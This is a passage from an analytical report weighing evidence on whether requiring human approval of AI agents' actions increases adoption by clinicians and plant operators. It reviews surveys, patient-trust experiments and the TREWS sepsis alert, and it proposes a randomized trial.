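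The interviewees were fairly comfortable with agents that handled scheduling or documentation, but more worried about tasks that involved risk or professional judgement. They wanted the organisation to specify what an agent may do alone, what needs approval and when a person must step in. A nurse feared that she would never feel finished at the end of a shift, because the agent would still be working in the background. The organisation should also put in writing who supervises the agent after she goes home, much as an operator hands over a console.

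The researchers reasonably conclude from the interviews that professionals can't take full responsibility for actions they can't observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct.

### Whom the public blames

Patients may judge a hospital more harshly when AI played a part in an injury. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 299 and 602 participants (*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, 2026). According to a summary by the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, participants were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, file a complaint and consider legal action when an adverse event involved AI than when it involved only a human physician. The reaction was weaker when they saw the physician as actively working with the AI rather than simply relying on it.

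Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* explains that the researchers defined an adverse event as an unintended injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. People react to both the injury and how the hospital reached its decision. However, what participants say they would do is weaker evidence than real complaints, and real patients often don't know how closely a physician reviewed the AI's work.

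The result gives hospitals a good reason to involve physicians properly, but also a reason to make them look involved. A hospital could reduce complaints by having a doctor tell each patient that she has reviewed the AI's advice, even if she had only 30 seconds to review it and caught almost nothing. Patients prefer this arrangement, which makes it more attractive to the hospital, but it could shift blame from the hospital to the doctor. She would then be the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish feared.

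A hospital that tells patients a physician has checked the AI's work should therefore be able to say how long she had to check it, what she could see, and what share of errors planted as a test similar reviewers catch. Regulators could ask for the same information after a serious incident, before anyone decides whether the mistake was hers.

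## Does a human in the loop increase adoption?

Keeping a professional in control of an agent could make her more willing to use it, but it could also give her so much checking to do that she gives up on it. There is little evidence on which effect is larger, partly because people use "adoption" to mean very different things.

### Five measures of adoption

A hospital can buy an agent that nobody opens. A doctor can try it once, use it every day but reject most of its advice, or follow its advice for a month and then stop. The table separates five measures of adoption, with an example of each from the earlier cases.

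| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The organisation has paid for or installed the agent | Hundreds of US hospitals deployed a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases |
| First use | A professional has tried it | About 70% of physicians in the Pakistan trial used the optional AI advice |
| Share of advice followed | How often professionals do what it recommends | Penda's officers fully followed 20% of the red alerts that experts reviewed |
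| Continued use | Professionals still use it after the pilot | AI has controlled the Yokkaichi column for more than four years |
| Authority granted | What it may do without consent | Operators at Yokkaichi typed in the AI's settings for six months before it took direct control |

A high score on one measure says little about the others. Yu (2026), in *Backcasting the Trust Gap*, reserves the word "adoption" for durable clinical use after the pilot phase, and warns that hospitals can go on evaluating tools without ever making them routine. (Yu works for a health technology company, and the article is a viewpoint with no new data.)

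Surveys that ask people whether they would use an agent answer none of the five questions. Respondents have to predict their own behaviour, often with a product they have never seen, and their answers depend on the wording. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries and found that 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care, but 71.4% preferred health care facilities that use it.

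Vendor surveys can be even less informative. According to *Three-fourths of Physicians Believe in AI* (2026), Doximity, which sells AI tools to physicians, found that 94% of physicians are using AI or interested in it. Because that figure combines physicians who use AI with those who are only interested, it doesn't show how many have adopted it.

### What US physicians say they use

The American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* asked US physicians about specific uses of AI, and 1,692 responded in January and early February 2026. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

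The survey report labels the 81% differently, as "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. It is therefore fairer to compare 38% with 72%, which is still a large increase. Some of the increase could come from changes to the survey, since the 2026 version listed two more uses than before and included physicians who had not finished the questionnaire.

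| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of the AI use that physicians reported is reading and writing. Only about one in six reported using it for assistive diagnosis, the use most directly tied to a clinical decision. A physician normally has the final say over both a visit note and a diagnosis, so human control can't explain why AI is more common for notes than for diagnosis. The difference in risk and the time it takes to check the output are more likely reasons.

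The survey also found more enthusiasm for documentation tools than use of them, with 57% to 58% of physicians saying they were enthusiastic and 28% using them.

All of these figures are self-reported, and a physician who uses AI to summarise one article a month counts the same as one who uses it with every patient. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), an AMA news story, reports OpenEvidence's own estimate that 40% of US doctors use its medical search tool daily. That is hard to reconcile with the 39% of physicians in the AMA survey who use AI to summarise research at all.

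When asked what would help them adopt AI tools, 88% of physicians said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring them, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Fewer than half gave that rating to a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, or to other physicians' use of the tool. Physicians most often ranked clear liability rules first among possible regulations.

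Physicians also want a say in which tools their practice adopts. In the survey, 55% wanted to be consulted and another 30% wanted to be responsible for the decision. A practice could involve them in that decision without asking them to approve every output.

### How clinicians came to use TREWS

The sepsis warning system TREWS is an early example of a tool that clinicians got used to in daily work. It uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk from the health record, and it replaced a simpler alert that fired when measurements crossed set limits. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed US hospital. The interviews took place between October 2018 and April 2019, after the system had been running on the wards for at least six months.

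Everyone preferred TREWS to the old alert, which was often wrong. One physician complained that it prompted for another blood test each time someone opened the chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

None of the clinicians fully understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against limits, as the old alert had done. They still trusted it because they had seen how it worked with different kinds of patients, heard colleagues or department heads recommend it, or read about how its developers had tested it. They could also question the developers and ask for changes to the display and the sensitivity of the alerts.

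One of those changes was to make TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted anyone, because clinicians wanted to check alerts against what they could see at the bedside. This probably made the alerts easier to accept but gave up some of the early warning. An operator at Port Arthur has the same difficulty checking a forecast that steam pressure will fall, because there may be nothing wrong yet for her to see.

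Henry and colleagues also cite two years of data from five hospitals, where TREWS generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 53% within an hour. Users of most other systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

Clinicians often evaluated a TREWS alert without agreeing with it. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so about 17,400 of roughly 28,100 evaluations did not confirm it. TREWS would look like a failure on the third of the five measures, even though clinicians were giving nearly every alert some attention and rejecting many of them, as they should with false alarms.

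Clinicians using TREWS saw themselves as responsible for every decision, and Henry and colleagues conclude that designers should preserve that responsibility to maintain adoption. But clinicians also had the final say under the old alert, which they disliked, so human control can't explain why they received the two systems differently. Better accuracy, fewer repeated alerts and the chance to influence the design are more likely causes.

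The study is limited to one hospital and 20 clinicians who were already using TREWS, so it leaves out clinicians who had avoided the system. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI.

### What colleagues think

A doctor may avoid an agent she considers useful because she worries what her colleagues will think. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read one of three versions of a case in which a physician recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The physician either used no AI, relied on generative AI as the main aid to the decision, or used it to verify a decision already made.

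| Rating of the physician (out of 7) | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |

Participants rated the physician's clinical skill more than two points lower when the physician used AI as the main aid. The drop was 56% smaller when the physician used AI only to verify. Participants also rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessment, at 4.30 out of 7, and a version customised for their institution as more useful, at 4.96. They evidently thought less of a colleague for using a tool they believed could help.

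This matters for approval gates because the agent normally writes its draft before the doctor has formed a view. To a colleague, signing that draft may look more like depending on AI than using it to verify a decision. A hospital could reduce the harm to the doctor's reputation by having her decide first, but that may lead to worse answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

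The penalty may also have shrunk. Yang and colleagues ran their survey in August and September 2024, with volunteers from one health system. AI use has become much more common among US physicians since then, and it is harder for doctors to look down on something most of their colleagues do. Where the stigma remains, doctors may hide their AI use rather than give it up, in which case surveys would undercount that use.

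### Does physician review reassure patients?

Patients affect adoption too, because a hospital will struggle to keep using an agent that its patients refuse. When researchers ask them, patients strongly prefer supervised AI. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, patients' average comfort with AI in diagnosis was 3.90 if a physician supervised it and 1.64 if nobody did. If the physician and the AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 67% wanted to follow the physician and 3% the AI. Participants in *Patients’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care* also treated human supervision as a prerequisite.

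In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people in two studies the same answers to medical questions, for instance about giving up smoking. The answers were labelled as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from AI together with a doctor. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and adding a doctor to the AI label made no difference to either rating.

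In the second study, participants said they were less willing to follow the advice under both AI labels. But the study also measured a small action as well as stated willingness, by letting participants save a link to the service. The link was saved by 19.3% of the doctor group, 18.5% of the AI group and 22.9% of the group shown the AI with a doctor, and neither AI group differed significantly from the doctor group.

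Perhaps the findings conflict partly because people value supervision more when they can see the alternative. The patients who rated their comfort considered AI both with and without a supervisor, which drew their attention to the difference. Each participant in the study by Reis and colleagues saw only one label. Real patients are probably more like the second group, since a clinic usually offers only one arrangement.

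Other experiments mostly fit this explanation. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) gave 3,030 people in Germany hospital scenarios that varied the AI's autonomy, reliability, transparency and cost. Autonomy explained at most 1.3% of the variation in people's answers, compared with up to 10.5% for reliability. They also describe a Danish study in which the most important factor in people's choice between three hospitals was whether physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment.

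In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 US patients to choose between pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Stating that a health professional had verified the results raised the likelihood of trust, as did stating that the app had regulatory approval, that it performed well, and what the AI adds to usual care. The increases ranged from 14.1% to 19.3%. These four facts also raised trust when patients rated labels one at a time, although each patient rated four labels and could have noticed what changed between them.

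How the physician uses the AI also seems to matter. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) asked members of the German public to imagine eye examinations. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in the image, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, found no such drop when the physician examined the image independently before looking at the AI's output.

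Patients and colleagues therefore seem to prefer a physician who judges first. But in both experiments, suggesting a diagnosis did not significantly change people's stated willingness to follow the advice, so the effect on what patients do may be small.

Reviewing an AI's output also can't protect a physician from people's doubts about AI in general. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,276 adults, people were less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI even for administration. The average score for that physician was 3.32, compared with 3.61 when the description didn't mention AI.

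### Controllers that operators switch off

Plants have long used automation that acts by itself but that operators can switch off. One example is advanced process control, software that uses a model of the process to coordinate several ordinary controllers at once, usually to run the plant closer to its most profitable limits. Engineers often judge it by its service factor, the share of time it is switched on when it could be running.

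The service factor is a good measure of continued use because it comes from plant records instead of people's opinions. It can still overstate how much the software does. For example, a controller may be on 95% of the time even though operators have given it almost no authority, by narrowing its limits so much that it can hardly move a valve.

A low service factor is also hard to interpret without knowing why operators switched the controller off. An operator may do so because a sensor has failed, because the controller's model no longer matches the plant after an equipment change, or because she doesn't understand what the controller is doing. The first two are sound decisions that call for maintenance, while the third might call for training or a better display. To learn from these decisions, plants should record the reason each time and whether the controller would have worked if left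 on.

An off switch doesn't guarantee adoption, as the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers showed. Poor records can also discourage people from using an agent. TechTarget's *Connected workers are industrial AI's proving ground* describes how an agent could recommend a repair based on a sensor reading when someone has already replaced the part, or treat a job as unfinished because the technician recorded its completion on paper. A person who reviews the agent's recommendations before they are carried out could catch both mistakes, but after rejecting a few such recommendations, she may reasonably decide the agent isn't worth her time.

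The article is trade journalism that draws on an interview with a vendor's chief executive, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also calls "human-in-the-loop" an overused phrase that vendors use to suggest that people remain in control.

### What the claim of higher trust rests on

Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for human control. In the abstract of *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, they report that AI with a human in the loop increases clinicians' trust compared with both automated AI and traditional approaches.

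The claim rests on a narrative review. The reviewers grouped findings by theme without pooling results or extracting data in a standard form, and they included theoretical frameworks as well as studies with data. The review therefore doesn't show how much trust rises, or how much of the support for the claim comes from measurement rather than argument.

Its selection of studies is a bigger problem for this claim. The reviewers left out studies that looked only at fully automated AI, so they could compare the two arrangements only where an included paper did so. It is also unclear what it means for clinicians to trust AI more than "traditional approaches", since those approaches contain no AI.

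Surveys of professionals' attitudes also provide support. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations at least partly, and 64% believed AI will always need human oversight. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* reports that 79% of 33 health workers in Kenya considered oversight very or extremely important.

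These answers show that professionals think someone should check the AI, but not that a doctor will use it more if she has to do the checking. She could want oversight and still stop using a tool that adds an hour of checking to her day.

### Reassurance and extra work

An approval gate probably helps adoption most at the start, when professionals know little about the agent and a veto limits their risk. The experiments with an adjustable forecasting model support this, since many more people chose the model when they could change its forecasts. The extra work from the gate builds up later, and it led Google's data centre operators to ask for the AI to have direct control.

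A gate could persuade more doctors to try an agent but leave fewer using it in the long run. Suppose 100 doctors are offered an agent. With a gate, 80 try it, but half of them tire of reviewing its work, so 40 still use it after a year. Without a gate, only 50 are willing to try it, but 45 still use it after a year. A three-month pilot would probably favour the gate, even though a one-year study would favour leaving it out.

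The balance also depends on how often the agent acts. If each review takes a minute, a doctor who receives five drafts a day spends five minutes on review and can reject any of them. With 100 drafts a day, she would spend an hour and 40 minutes. The same review requirement could therefore increase adoption of an agent that handles a few risky decisions and reduce adoption of one that handles many routine ones.

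Some of the reassurance may not require an approval step. *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, a qualitative study in Germany, found that voluntary use was one of the factors that promoted acceptance. A doctor who can switch an agent off for her own patients has a real form of control, and having that option takes almost none of her time on an ordinary day.

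### The same agent with and without a gate

None of the studies described here gave professionals the same working agent with and without a requirement for human approval and tracked who kept using it. TREWS replaced a different, less accurate alert. The patient experiments varied the labels on hypothetical care, and the adjustable forecasts were tested in a laboratory task. At Yokkaichi, the AI moved from making recommendations to direct control, but the operators had already used it for six months, so comparing the two periods would not separate the effect of requiring their consent from the effect of familiarity.

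Comparing hospitals that require human approval of an agent's actions with hospitals that don't would also be misleading. Managers are likely to require approval for the riskiest tasks and for the agents they trust least. If doctors use those agents less, they may be put off by the risk or by the agent itself rather than by the approval step.

A fair test would randomly assign professionals to one of three versions of the same agent for a low-risk task, such as renewing a stable patient's prescription. The first version would wait for the professional's approval before acting. The second would act within set limits, and the professional could switch it off. The third would act within the same limits under a central team's supervision, but individual professionals couldn't switch it off. Comparing the first two would show how much requiring approval changes adoption beyond the effect of an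 off switch, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the off switch itself.

Researchers would need about 150 professionals in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in six-month use from 60% to 75%. They would need more if they assigned whole clinics rather than individuals, because colleagues influence each other. A health system could recruit that many, but a single process unit has far too few operators. A plant could instead alternate between the two versions every few weeks, although operators might carry habits from one version into the next.

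The researchers would also have to define use carefully. An agent that needs approval for each action does nothing if everyone ignores it, but one that doesn't need approval keeps acting unless somebody stops it, so it will look more widely adopted even if nobody likes it. One remedy is to have all the professionals work with more than one version and then let them choose which they want for the following month. The researchers should also plant some errors and count how many each group catches, since wider use is no benefit if it comes from people who have stopped checking.
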